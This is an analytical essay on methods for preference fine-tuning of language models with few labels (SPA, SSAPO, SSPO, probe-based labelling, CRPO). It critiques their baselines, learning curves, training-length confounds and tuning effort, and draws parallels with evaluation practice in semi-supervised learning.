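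Papers that use UltraFeedback sometimes treat its preference labels as human annotations, although a GPT-4 model produced them. In *Spread Preference Annotation*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) present their method, SPA, as one for "a very small amount of human-annotated preference data", but their main experiments use UltraFeedback's labels. Their main benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, also uses a GPT-4 model as its standard judge. The policy therefore learns from one GPT-4 model's preferences and is scored on another's, so a few labels probably improve its score more than they would with human annotators and human judges.

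### What is scarce in each setting

Experiments with few labels can simulate different kinds of shortage. SPA uses 2,000 labelled pairs and another 58,000 unlabelled prompts, which resembles the situation of a company with plenty of user queries but little money for annotation. SSPO's tests on business and medical text simulate a shortage of experts.

Preference data can also be scarce because the source text is limited. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to continue Shakespeare's sonnets, with 131 sonnets for training. They used Shakespeare's lines as the chosen responses and the model's attempts as the rejected ones, so they needed no annotators, but they could not get more prompts.

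Preference data can also be scarce because few speakers of a language are available to label it. In *Language Chain in Alignment*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a GPT-5 model to translate 3,000 UltraFeedback pairs into Chinese, Indonesian, Korean, Swahili and Bengali, and trained on 90% of them. Their method, CRPO, also uses the English originals. Because the labels come from the English versions too, the experiment simulates having a small dataset in Swahili but does not capture the preferences of Swahili speakers.

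Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, come closest to studying a shortage of annotators. They fit a probe, a simple linear classifier, to the model's internal activations on 500 labelled pairs. They then use the probe to label up to 50,000 more pairs for training with DPO or another method. Most of their tests use public datasets such as HH-RLHF, which has human labels. One test uses PRISM, a dataset that records who gave each label, and takes its 500 labels from people aged 18 to 24 in Africa.

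Percentages can make a dataset sound smaller than it is. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) reports beating DPO with "just 20% of human annotations". On HH-RLHF that is 34,000 labels, 17 times as many as SPA uses.

| Setting | Labelled pairs | Share of the dataset | Other data | Shortage imitated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPA | 2,000 | 3.3% of UltraFeedback | 58,000 prompts | labels |
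| SSPO, general | 611 or 6,113 | 1% or 10% of UltraFeedback | 20,786 unpaired responses | labels |
| SSPO, business | 125 or 1,255 | 1% or 10% | unpaired responses | experts |
| SSPO, medical | 1,093 | 1% | unpaired responses | experts |
| Feng and Yang, sonnets | 65, 97 or 325 | all available | none | prompts |
| CRPO, per language | 2,700 | about 4% of UltraFeedback | the same pairs in English | annotators |
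| Galatolo and Beloucif, HH-RLHF | 500 | 1% of the pairs used | 50,000 unlabelled pairs | labels |
| Galatolo and Beloucif, PRISM | 500 | about 2% | about 27,000 pairs, mostly from other groups | annotators |
| Afzali and colleagues | 34,000 | 20% of HH-RLHF | about 136,000 unlabelled pairs | labels, mildly |

A result from one row may not apply to another. SPA, for instance, could not be used in the sonnet task, which has no spare prompts.

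### SPA step by step

SPA is worth following closely because later papers copy its set-up. Kim and colleagues start from Mistral-7B after SFT on UltraChat and proceed as follows:

1. Train with DPO on the 2,000 seed pairs for three passes.
2. Take 8,000 new prompts and have the resulting policy write two responses to each.
3. Let the same policy decide which response is better.
4. Train the policy with DPO on these new pairs for one pass, using the policy from before this round as the reference model.
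5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with 20,000 new prompts, and then with 30,000.

Step 3 uses the reward that DPO implies. If $\pi_{i-1}$ is the policy from the previous round and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ the model before any preference training, the policy's preference for $y_1$ over $y_2$ is

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2\mid x) = \sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_{i-1}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_1\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_{i-1}(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_2\mid x)}\Big)$$

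and $y_1$ becomes the chosen response if this is above one half. In other words, the winner is the response whose probability has gained more (or lost less) from training so far.

Some of these pseudo-labels will be wrong, so SPA softens the labels of the 10% of pairs with the least confident preferences, treating each label as having a 10% chance of being reversed. It measures confidence using an approximation of a policy with more training, which it obtains by extrapolating from the reference model through the current policy to a point slightly beyond it.

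GPT-4 provides no new labels after step 1, so in later rounds the model can only apply what it already knew, or learned from the seed pairs, to new responses.

| Model | GPT-4 labels | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0 | 7.58% | 4.72% | 6.34 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 9.03% | 7.68% | 6.81 |
| DPO (Zephyr) | about 60,000 | 11.75% | 10.03% | 6.87 |
| SPA, three rounds | 2,000 | 15.39% | 21.13% | 6.94 |

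Zephyr is a published recipe for applying DPO to the full dataset. Kim and colleagues reran it with their own SFT model and a cleaned version of the data, which makes the comparison fairer than using its published score.

SPA beats the full-data model using a thirtieth of the labels, but the two also differ in the responses they were trained on. The full-data model was trained on responses from other models, while SPA was trained on 116,000 fresh responses from its own policy over three rounds. Fresh responses can help by themselves, because they show the policy's current mistakes. The comparison lacks a baseline that has all the labels and also generates new responses.

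Two other experiments by Kim and colleagues help separate these effects. In the first, they kept the three rounds of fresh responses but used PairRM, a reward model trained on about 500,000 comparisons, to label them. The resulting model scored 11.87%, about the same as the full-data model, so fresh responses alone don't explain SPA's 15.39%.

The second experiment covered only round two, and every version started from the same policy, which scored 10.57%. SPA's labels raised this to 15.08% and PairRM's to 13.57%, about two thirds of the improvement from SPA's. Labels based only on the policy's probability for each response, without dividing by the SFT model's probability, still raised it to 12.83%. SPA's labeling method seems to help, but any of these labels gave a good part of the gain in that round.

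The seed labels may not be essential either. When Kim and colleagues started from an instruction-tuned Mistral model and used no seed labels, the length-controlled win rate still rose from 10.14% to 11.59%.

Part of the improvement came from longer responses, which grew from an average of 901 characters after SFT to 2,749 after two rounds of SPA. This helps explain why the raw win rate rose so much more than the length-controlled one. When Kim and colleagues penalised long responses during labelling, the average fell to 2,448 characters and the length-controlled win rate after two rounds fell from 16.23% to 14.46%. Without the penalty, a third round lowered the length-controlled win rate from 16.23% to 15.39%, so the last 30,000 prompts raised only the raw win rate.

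SPA's lead over DPO with the same 2,000 labels was also much smaller on other models. It was 6.4 points of length-controlled win rate on Mistral, but 2.1 points on Phi-2, 1.1 on Phi-3-14B and 0.9 on Llama-3-8B. Kim and colleagues changed some settings for these models, including the number of rounds, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, SPA's gain on a newer model would probably be closer to the smaller figures.

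### Stackelberg self-annotation

*Stackelberg Self-Annotation* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reuses SPA's model, its 2,000 seed labels and its split of the remaining prompts, and adds protection against wrong pseudo-labels. It treats training as a Stackelberg game, which has a leader and a follower. The policy moves first, and an adversary then changes the preference data to hurt it as much as possible. The adversary can shift the reward gaps between chosen and rejected responses by at most ε on average. The policy then trains on the altered data.

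The SSAPO method reached a length-controlled win rate of 24.44% on Mistral, compared with 15.39% for SPA. Its MT-Bench score was 6.68, lower than the 6.81 for plain DPO on the seed labels.

Chu and colleagues took most of their baseline scores, including SPA's on Mistral, directly from Kim and colleagues' paper, which is risky because the two groups' training or evaluation may differ. In Chu and colleagues' own tests, setting ε to zero removes the adversary's effect and leaves repeated DPO on self-labelled responses, much like SPA without its softened labels. This version scored 19.76%, whereas Kim and colleagues reported 14.41% for SPA without softened labels. Differences in training or evaluation may therefore account for about five points, and the adversary accounts for at most 4.7.

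Even those 4.7 points are hard to credit to the theory. Chu and colleagues include a lemma for the case where the adversary can move the gaps anywhere, and there the worst-case loss is simply

$$\text{average DPO loss} + \epsilon$$

Adding a constant does not change which policy is best, so in this case the robust method and DPO have the same solution. Any benefit has to come from the limits that the practical algorithm places on the gaps, or from its approximations. The algorithm replaces the smooth loss with straight-line segments. Using seven segments instead of six lowered the score from 23.20% to 19.05%, although it should only have made the approximation more accurate. Chu and colleagues suspect an unstable solver, but whatever the cause, this minor technical choice changed the score by almost as much as the adversary did.

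Chu and colleagues also swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a quarter of the seed pairs. The Mistral model's score fell, as expected, from 26.90% to 19.70%, but the Llama-3-8B model's score rose from 33.33% to 43.74%. They suggest that the noise acted as regularisation. A ten-point gain from wrong labels seems more likely to mean that scores vary a lot between runs, or that the seed labels contribute little to the result.

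### Learning curves

SPA and SSAPO both have a headline result at one label count. A single random subset at a single size is weak evidence, because the subset may happen to suit one method and the size may happen to flatter it. A learning curve, which plots score against the number of labels, deals with the second problem, and repeating each size with several random draws deals with the first. Kim and colleagues did some of this. Their curve, after two rounds of SPA, gives these length-controlled win rates:

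| Seed labels | About 500 (0.8%) | About 1,000 (1.7%) | 2,000 (3.3%) | About 6,000 (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 7.85% | 7.68% | 9.03% | 11.37% |
| SPA | 10.36% | 12.36% | 16.23% | 18.52% |

SPA leads at every size tested, which is stronger evidence than a lead at one size. But its lead is smallest with the fewest labels, although the method is meant to help when labels are scarce. The lead is 2.5 points with about 500 labels and 7.2 points with 2,000, so a paper that tested only one size could have reported either margin.

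The left side of the table also shows that training with DPO on 500 or even 1,000 labels barely changed the SFT model's score of 7.58% under these settings. The DPO baseline in the SSPO paper showed much the same pattern. With 2,000 labels, SPA scored between 13.77% and 16.38% across three draws of the seed data, so small differences along the curve mean little.

A curve can also express an advantage in labels, which is often more useful than a difference in win rate. Let $S_{\text{DPO}}(n)$ be DPO's score with $n$ labels. If a new method scores $s$ with $m$ labels, find the $n^*$ for which

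$$S_{\text{DPO}}(n^*) = s$$

If DPO needs $n^*$ labels to match the score that a new method reaches with $m$, then $n^*/m$ is the number of labels DPO needs for each one the new method uses. SPA scores 10.36% with about 500 labels. DPO passes that score between 2,000 and 6,000 labels, and interpolating on a logarithmic scale gives about 3,700, so DPO would need seven to eight times as many labels as SPA. Kim and colleagues don't make this calculation, and it is rough, since an error of one point in SPA's score would put $n^*$ anywhere from about 2,300 to 6,000.

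With 1,000 labels, SPA scores 12.36%, while DPO reaches only 11.75% with the whole dataset. The calculation therefore has no answer, because on these data no number of labels would let DPO catch up. When a baseline levels off below a new method's score, the new method must provide something that more labels don't, so the value of SPA's labels can't explain the whole gain. The fresh responses are the most likely explanation for the rest.

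#### How quickly DPO levels off

In *Insights into Alignment*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) trained the same SFT version of Mistral-7B with DPO, IPO, KTO and CPO (a DPO variant without a reference model) on UltraFeedback subsets of different sizes. All four methods scored highest on MT-Bench with between 1,000 and 10,000 pairs, and did worse with the full 63,000. Saeidi and colleagues conclude that preference training after SFT does not need much data.

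This looks hard to reconcile with Kim and colleagues' curve, where 1,000 labels produced no improvement. The choice of benchmark probably explains much of the difference, because the number of labels needed depends heavily on the score used. In Kim and colleagues' results, 2,000 labels gave DPO 89% of the full-data improvement on MT-Bench, but only 35% of the improvement in length-controlled win rate.

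The decline on larger datasets could instead be due to longer training, not harm from the extra labels. Saeidi and colleagues trained for one pass in batches of 8, so 1,000 pairs meant 125 updates and 63,000 pairs meant almost 7,900. With more updates, the models could move further from the reference model. The learning rate and the β of 0.1 were the same throughout, and these settings may be bad for long training.

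Galatolo and Beloucif's newer experiments, on models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families, show a plateau but no decline. They kept the probe's 500 labels fixed and compared the resulting policy with DPO policies trained on more and more original labels from HH-RLHF. Averaged over five models, the share of comparisons that the ordinary DPO policy won was:

| Labels for ordinary DPO | 500 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
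|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share won | 31% | 34% | 51% | 61% | 64% |

The averages are calculated from the paper's tables, since the paper does not report them. The probe does as well or better in the remaining comparisons. Increasing the number of labels from 500 to 5,000 added about 30 points, and increasing it to 50,000 added another 3.

Galatolo and Beloucif estimate that ordinary DPO overtakes the probe between 1,000 and 2,500 labels, although for Gemma 3 4B it was already slightly ahead at 1,000. On this reading, one label used with the probe is worth between two and five used with ordinary DPO. That saving is useful but far smaller than their abstract suggests, where they call the method competitive with baselines that have 50 to 100 times as many labels.

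The evidence for the larger claim comes mostly from other losses, particularly IPO. With IPO, the policy trained on the probe's labels often beat the one trained on 50,000 original labels. But on UltraFeedback and Nectar, another dataset with AI labels, IPO policies trained on completely random labels beat those trained on the probe's labels in all ten comparisons. This suggests that something other than label quality determined the results, so the IPO experiments are poor evidence about how many labels a method needs.

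Even the factor of two to five may be too high. Galatolo and Beloucif list one pass over the data, batches of 64 and a warm-up of 100 updates, during which the learning rate rises from zero. If the small baselines used these settings, DPO with 500 labels had only eight updates and reached at most 8% of the intended learning rate. With 5,000 labels it had about 78 updates, still within the warm-up, while the policy trained on the probe's 50,000 labels had about 780. The steep part of the curve may therefore reflect longer training as much as additional labels.

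Training for a fixed number of passes always causes this problem, because larger datasets then get more updates. Fixing the number of updates instead repeats each pair in a small dataset many times, which makes overfitting more likely. It is better to choose the length of training separately for each dataset size, using some of the labels for validation and counting them in the label budget.

#### Pairs or prompts

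Plotting results against the number of pairs can also be misleading. Feng and Yang used chrF, a score out of 100 for overlapping strings of characters, to measure how closely a continued sonnet matched the original. DPO on 97 pairs raised the score by 0.19 points, and DPO on 65 pairs from sonnets that SFT had not used raised it by 0.28. They then made 325 pairs from the same 65 sonnets by keeping five rejected continuations for each. DPO on these pairs gave no improvement, and the best version of the model was the one before DPO began.

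The fivefold increase in pairs added no new prompts or chosen responses. All these differences are tiny, however. For the SFT model, the standard deviation between repeated rounds of sampling was 0.28 points, and the development set has only 12 sonnets. Feng and Yang's stated loss also omits the reference model, so it isn't quite DPO. The experiment is more useful for showing that the number of pairs can overstate the amount of new data than for measuring how well DPO works.

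### Datasets that are small to begin with

The UltraFeedback experiments all use random subsets of a large dataset to stand in for small datasets, but the two differ in some respects. A random sample of 2,000 pairs still includes instructions from six collections and responses from 17 models of very different quality. A team that collects 2,000 labels for its own product may have a narrow range of prompts and, for each prompt, two similar responses from one model, which are harder to tell apart. The team may also use whichever annotators are easiest to recruit, whereas a random subset represents the full dataset by design.

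The experimenters also have an advantage over such a team in choosing training settings. Kim and colleagues could start from recipes that others had developed on the whole of UltraFeedback, including a learning rate and a value of β. Someone with an unusual task and 500 labels has no larger dataset on which to tune these settings.

The source of the labels may matter more than any of this. Galatolo and Beloucif asked instruction-tuned models to label pairs themselves and checked how often they matched the original labels, where guessing would score 50%:

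| Model | HH-RLHF (human labels) | UltraFeedback (AI labels) | Nectar (AI labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 48.7% | 54.4% | 66.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 51.2% | 63.4% | 85.0% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 47.2% | 71.2% | 89.9% |

The largest model reproduced most of the AI labels but did no better than chance on the human ones. Human labels are noisy, and annotators of HH-RLHF agree with each other only about 63% of the time, but that is still above the 50% expected by chance. The probe reached 57% to 62% on the same data, so the labels contain a pattern that can be learned. SPA gets its labels from a policy's log-ratios rather than by asking a model, so these figures don't apply to it directly, but they suggest that methods in which a model labels its own data will look better on UltraFeedback than on human preferences.

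The gap could be even wider for groups whose preferences differ from those in the usual training data. On PRISM, Galatolo and Beloucif found that the activations of pretrained models separated a group's chosen responses from its rejected ones, but much or all of this separation disappeared in the publicly released versions that had undergone SFT and preference training. A model aligned with the majority's preferences may therefore be a poor annotator for a minority.

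CRPO's baseline results show that the number of preference labels is a poor guide to how well DPO will work for a new population. SFT plus DPO used translations of the same 2,700 pairs, with the same labels, in all five languages. Across three models, its length-controlled win rate against SFT alone was between 51% and 65% in Chinese, Indonesian and Korean. It was between 28% and 46% in Swahili and between 25% and 35% in Bengali, so adding DPO made the models worse in those two languages. The translations may be poorer in Swahili and Bengali, and the models are certainly weaker in them.

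Direct tests on naturally small groups are rare. In Galatolo and Beloucif's PRISM experiment, the probe learned from 500 labels given by young people in Africa and then labelled the whole dataset, while the baseline trained on all the labelled data from that group. They used text embeddings to measure how similar each policy's responses were to the group's original ones, because a language-model judge might not share the group's preferences. In their table, the probe's policy was closer in six of eight comparisons but less close in the two that used DPO. Most of the differences were below 0.03 on a scale where identical texts score 1. Similarity captures style more than quality, as they acknowledge, and nobody from the group judged the responses.

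Even 500 labels is a lot for one person to provide. If an expert comparison takes 5 to 10 minutes, as the SSPO paper assumes, one expert would need 42 to 83 hours to provide them. The 125 business pairs are therefore a more realistic test of personal or specialist data than most settings in use.

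## Comparisons that give the baseline the same data and training

In many of the experiments above, the new method had advantages over DPO besides a better use of labels. SPA trained on 116,000 fresh responses that its DPO baselines did not use, and SSPO trained on 20,786 unpaired ones. A matched control removes such advantages, so that the two methods differ only in the claimed improvement. It gives both methods the same data, a comparable amount of training, and equal tuning effort, and it counts validation labels in the label budget. SSPO is a good example to work through because Lee and colleagues ran a large part of such a control and reported it in an appendix.

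### How SSPO uses unpaired responses

SSPO scores a response with SimPO's reward $r$, which is β times the average log-probability per token, and looks for the threshold δ that best separates chosen responses from rejected ones. The expected share of mistakes at a given threshold is

$$R(\delta) = P(s=1)\int_{-\infty}^{\delta} p(r\mid s=1)\,dr \;+\; P(s=0)\int_{\delta}^{\infty} p(r\mid s=0)\,dr$$

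where $s=1$ marks a chosen response and $s=0$ a rejected one. The integrals measure how many chosen responses fall below the threshold and how many rejected ones lie above it. SSPO minimises this estimate in each batch and smooths the resulting threshold $\hat\delta$ with a moving average over batches.

An unpaired response counts as winning above $\hat\delta$ and as losing below it, and the loss compares it with an imaginary response whose reward equals the threshold:

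$$\ell = \begin{cases} -P(s=1)\,\log\sigma(r-\hat\delta) & \text{if winning} \\ -P(s=0)\,\log\sigma(\hat\delta-r) & \text{if losing} \end{cases}$$

The prior $P(s=1)$ is a setting that the experimenter chooses, and Lee and colleagues use 0.5.

For a winning response, this loss acts much as SFT does, by raising the response's probability. The strength of SSPO's effect is proportional to $\sigma(\hat\delta-r)$, so it weakens as the reward rises above the threshold. (This follows from Lee and colleagues' formula, although they describe a strong effect for responses far above the threshold.) For a losing response, SSPO lowers the probability, which SFT never does. How much SSPO differs from SFT therefore depends largely on how many unpaired responses fall below the threshold.

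A schedule controls the balance between the two kinds of data. The total loss is $\gamma'$ times the loss on the labelled pairs plus $1-\gamma'$ times the loss on the unpaired responses, with

$$\gamma' = \max\Big\{\frac{n_L}{n_L+n_U},\; e^{-\lambda\tau}\Big\}$$

Here $n_L$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of labelled pairs and unpaired responses, τ counts the updates and λ sets the speed of decay. Training uses almost only the labelled pairs at first, while the threshold is still unreliable, then shifts towards the pseudo-labels. With 611 pairs and 20,786 unpaired responses, the weight on the labelled pairs ends at about 0.03. At λ = 0.01, a value from the paper's word-length experiment, the weight would reach that value after about 355 updates.

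The threshold is based on little data in this setting. If the two datasets are shuffled together, a batch of 64 examples contains fewer than two labelled pairs on average. The moving average effectively covers about 20 batches, so it includes fewer than 40 labelled pairs.

### DPO with the same unpaired responses

The control in the appendix keeps the DPO loss on the labelled pairs and adds ordinary SFT on the same unpaired responses $y_u$:

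$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO+SFT}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda_{\text{SFT}}\,\big(-\log\pi_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)\big)$$

Lee and colleagues set $\lambda_{\text{SFT}}$ to 1 and did the same for SimPO, using a length-normalised SFT term. The table combines these results with those from their main table and from a version of SSPO without a schedule. All the models start from Mistral-7B-Instruct, and the scores are AlpacaEval 2 win rates.

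| Method | Length-controlled, 1% of labels | Raw, 1% | Length-controlled, 10% | Raw, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 17.0% | 12.8% | 18.0% | 13.6% |
| DPO + SFT | 26.5% | 17.0% | 29.5% | 19.5% |
| SimPO | 13.2% | 13.3% | 18.1% | 12.9% |
| SimPO + SFT | 25.1% | 16.6% | 27.3% | 17.3% |
| SSPO, γ′ fixed at 0.5 | 26.0% | 17.2% | 29.3% | 19.8% |
| SSPO | 26.7% | 18.1% | 30.0% | 20.7% |

With 1% of the labels, SSPO beats plain DPO by 9.7 points of length-controlled win rate, and the control beats DPO by 9.5. With 10%, the margins are 12.0 and 11.5 points. The gap between SSPO and the control is somewhat larger on raw win rate, where they beat DPO by 5.3 and 4.2 points with 1% of the labels and by 7.1 and 5.9 points with 10%. On MT-Bench, SSPO scores 0.1 higher than the control with 1% of the labels and the same with 10%.

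A gap of 0.2 points corresponds to fewer than two of the benchmark's 805 prompts, and the control's scores, like those in the main table, have no error bars.

DPO plus SFT would also support the paper's headline claim. With 1% of the labels, it beats every baseline in the main table trained with 10%, and it matches SPA trained on all 61,135 pairs, which scored 26.2%. SSPO's threshold is therefore not necessary for 611 labels to do better than 6,113.

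SimPO plus SFT is arguably the closer control, because SSPO uses SimPO's loss on the labelled pairs. SSPO leads it by 1.6 points with 1% of the labels and by 2.7 with 10%, so the pseudo-labels and the schedule may well improve on SimPO. But a team choosing a method would want to compare SSPO with the best simple alternative, which here is DPO plus SFT.

#### The explanation for the remaining gap

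Lee and colleagues attribute SSPO's remaining lead to how it selects among unpaired responses. DPO plus SFT imitates every unpaired response, whatever its quality, while SSPO reinforces those above the threshold and suppresses the others. They conclude that SSPO's performance is "not merely a result of data scale". The mechanism is plausible, but it explains at most the few tenths of a point by which SSPO beats DPO plus SFT on the length-controlled score.

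Lee and colleagues' own ablations, which change one part of the method at a time, also suggest that SSPO's lead is fragile. With 10% of the labels, SSPO scores between 25.6% and 29.0% at every prior they tried other than 0.5, below the control's 29.5%. Fixing γ′ at 0.5 also puts it slightly below the control at both label counts. They describe SSPO as robust because these variants still beat the baselines in the main table, but SSPO beats the matched control only with both its best prior and its schedule.

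The paper's case studies have a similar problem. For one of them, Lee and colleagues looked for benchmark questions that resembled something in the unpaired data but nothing in the labelled data. One question was how to sew a button on a shirt. UltraChat contains a step-by-step guide to this, which SSPO labelled as winning. The SSPO policy answers with a numbered guide, while the KTO policy gives a couple of unhelpful sentences. But KTO never trained on the UltraChat guide, so the example can't separate the benefit of the pseudo-label from the benefit of having seen the text. An answer from DPO plus SFT would have been more informative. Lee and colleagues could also have trained KTO on the same responses, with all of them marked as desirable.

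#### Controls that are still missing

SFT on the unpaired responses without any preference labels would show whether the 611 labels matter. Going from 611 to 6,113 labels raises the score of DPO plus SFT by 3.0 points, which suggests that labels do contribute, although each pass then also includes about a quarter more examples. Adding UltraChat has an effect about three times as large.

It isn't obvious why UltraChat should help so much. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, a Mistral-7B model instruction-tuned on UltraChat scored only 7.58% before preference training. Mistral-7B-Instruct starts much higher, so one might expect imitating the same corpus to hold it back. The SFT term may interact usefully with the preference loss, or the longer training may matter more than the text. An SFT-only run would help distinguish these explanations.

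Another useful control would keep SSPO's loss and schedule but assign pseudo-labels at random in the same proportions. If the score stayed near 26.7%, the threshold would not be identifying the "latent preference signals" that Lee and colleagues credit for the method's performance.

They also ran the matched control only for Mistral on UltraFeedback. Their main table compares length-controlled win rates at equal label counts in 14 settings (seven combinations of model and dataset, each at two label counts). SSPO leads in ten, is practically tied with the best baseline in two, and trails in two. Both losses are on Meerkat-7B, a medical model based on Mistral. With 1% of the medical labels, plain DPO scores 8.7% and SSPO 7.6%. With 10%, SSRM, which trains a reward model on pseudo-labels, scores 13.1% and SSPO 12.0%. The paper's statement that SSPO "consistently and significantly outperforms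 all baseline methods" is therefore too strong, even without giving the baselines the same data and training.

### Comparable training

Giving DPO the unpaired responses also gives it far more training, and the amount of training differs enormously between the methods in the main table. Against DPO's ten or so updates at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, SSPO's two passes over 21,397 examples give it about 670 at 10⁻⁵. Multiplying the number of updates by the learning rate gives a crude measure of how far training can move the weights:

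$$\text{DPO: } 10 \times 5\times10^{-7} = 5\times10^{-6} \qquad \text{SSPO: } 670 \times 10^{-5} = 6.7\times10^{-3}$$

SSPO's figure is more than 1,300 times as large. The paper doesn't make this comparison, but it follows from the listed settings, ignoring any change in the learning rate during training. The running times also differ. Lee and colleagues report 2.7 hours per pass for SSPO on two GPUs. At the same speed, DPO's single pass over 611 pairs would take about five minutes, or a little longer because DPO also has to run the reference model.

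The earlier evidence that DPO barely changed Mistral's score is weaker than it looks, because the main table has no row for the untrained models and the 17.1% for untrained Mistral-7B-Instruct came from another group. That group scored untrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct at 26.0%, whereas Lee and colleagues' DPO baseline for that model scored 12.1% with 1% of the labels. About ten updates at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ can hardly have lowered the score by 14 points. The two groups must have run the benchmark differently, so their agreement on Mistral could be a coincidence. SSPO's best Llama score, 20.7%, is also below the other group's score for the untrained model. Scoring the untrained models in the same way as the others would have settled both questions with little extra work.

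Lee and colleagues searched learning rates from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁴. If they ran the whole search for DPO, higher rates did worse, and the low rate was not an arbitrary handicap. However, they list a single pass over the data for DPO in every setting, so the search can't show how DPO would have done with longer training.

Training DPO for 670 updates as well would take about 70 passes over the 611 pairs, which risks the overfitting described earlier. To find a fair training length, an experimenter could instead train the DPO baseline for 1, 3, 10 and 30 passes, pick the best using validation data, and publish all four scores. Readers could then see whether the baseline was still improving when training stopped.

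The control brings the amount of training closer to equal. Even one pass over the unpaired responses takes about 325 updates, so DPO plus SFT must have trained far longer than plain DPO. But Lee and colleagues' table of training settings omits the control, so its learning rate and number of passes are unclear. The recovered 9.5 points could come from the additional text, the additional training, or both.

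### Equal tuning effort

The more settings an experimenter tries, the better the best result looks, even when all the settings are equally good. If chance error in the scores has a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 5 equally good settings will look about 1.2 points better than it is, and the best of 50 about 2.2 points better. Trying 50 settings for one method and 5 for another therefore favors the first by about a point, which is larger than SSPO's length-controlled lead over DPO plus SFT at either label count.

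New methods usually have more settings to try. SSPO has all of SimPO's settings plus the prior and the decay rate. The control, DPO plus SFT, adds $\lambda_{\text{SFT}}$ to DPO's settings, but Lee and colleagues give results only for a value of 1. This value doesn't weight the two parts of the loss equally, because they have different scales. At the start of training, the DPO loss with β = 0.1 pushes up the log-probability of a chosen response with a weight of 0.05, while the SFT term as they write it pushes up the log-probability of an unpaired response with a weight of 1. The control would then be mostly SFT. If their code averages the SFT loss over tokens, as many implementations do, a response of 300 tokens has a weight of only about 0.003 and DPO dominates instead. Either way, there is no particular reason to expect the best value to be 1, so a tuned control might score higher than 26.5%.

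Researchers in semi-supervised learning ran into these problems years before those working on preference fine-tuning did. A semi-supervised method learns from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. To test one, researchers would take a fully labelled set of images, discard most of the labels, and compare the method with a classifier trained only on the images that were still labelled. Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018), in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, suspected that many of these classifiers were poor baselines. Two earlier papers had reported accuracies up to 15 percentage points apart for supposedly the same baseline.

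They rebuilt the methods on one shared network and gave each of them, and the labelled-only baseline, 1,000 tuning trials. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with 4,000 labels, the error rates changed as follows:

| Method | Original paper: labels only → with unlabelled data | Equal tuning: labels only → with unlabelled data |
|---|---|---|
| Π-Model | 34.85% → 12.36% | 20.26% → 16.37% |
| Mean Teacher | 20.66% → 12.31% | 20.26% → 15.87% |

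The Π-Model's improvement shrank from 22.5 points to 3.9, mostly because the baseline got much better. Mean Teacher's shrank from 8.4 to 4.4, though its baseline hardly changed, so a weak baseline can't fully explain the smaller improvements. Oliver and colleagues used a different network, which may not have suited the methods as well as the original ones did. Another paper had reported an improvement of only 2.3 points for the Π-Model, less than the 3.9 Oliver and colleagues found, so equal tuning makes a comparison fairer but doesn't always make the margin smaller.

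### Validation labels in the budget

Tuning also requires labels, so a comparison that appears to use few labels can use many. Oliver and colleagues give the example of SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Researchers usually trained on 1,000 labels but chose their settings using a validation set of roughly 7,000. Anyone who really had 8,000 labels would train on most of them.

*True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) makes the same criticism of research on prompting, where a language model learns a task from a handful of examples. Earlier studies had used large held-out sets to choose the prompt or the training settings. The paper tested two standard ways to choose them using only the few given examples. Cross-validation repeatedly holds out some of the examples and tests on them, and minimum description length favours choices that predict each new example well from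 the previous ones. With either method, the chosen prompts were barely better than random ones and much worse than those chosen with held-out data. The selected models often did worse than randomly chosen ones.

The same difficulty arises with preference pairs. Suppose a team holds back 61 of its 611 pairs, and its model gives the chosen response the higher reward in 65% of them. The standard error of that accuracy is

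$$\sqrt{\frac{0.65\times 0.35}{61}} \approx 0.061$$

or about 6 points, so the validation pairs could identify a disastrous learning rate but could not separate two reasonable ones. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take about 2,300 validation pairs, almost four times the whole budget. With so few labels, a method that works acceptably at its default settings is worth more than one that needs careful tuning.

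Lee and colleagues include validation pairs in their stated label budget, but the budget would still be incomplete if they chose "the best performing value" of the learning rate by its benchmark score. Each AlpacaEval 2 run uses 805 judgments by GPT-4 Turbo, so trying six learning rates would take 4,830 judgments, about eight times the 611 preference labels in the training and validation data together. Choosing settings by their scores on the test itself would also favour whichever method had more settings to try.

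Recent preference papers follow these rules unevenly. Of those in the previous section, Kim and colleagues came close to a matched control when they compared different labellers in round two. Chu and colleagues did not, because they borrowed their baseline scores, and neither did Galatolo and Beloucif, who trained their baselines only briefly.

In *Learning from Noisy Preferences*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) work on image generation and take their "unlabelled" data from the existing preference pairs. Plain DPO can train on the same pairs, which makes matching much easier. For SSPO, the matched comparison exists but is easy to miss. On their ICLR 2026 poster, Lee and colleagues compare SSPO with plain DPO and repeat the claim about 1% and 10% of the labels, but leave out the control.

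### When the extra data are the contribution

One reasonable objection to requiring equal data is that a method that can use unpaired responses is useful whatever the source of its improvement. Plain DPO can't use them, and many teams have plenty. If labels are expensive and text is cheap, a comparison at an equal label budget is the one that matters to the person paying. Semi-supervised learning exists to make use of unlabelled data, and nobody would call it unfair that such a method sees unlabelled images. In Oliver and colleagues' matched tests, every semi-supervised method they tried still beat the baseline trained only on labelled data.

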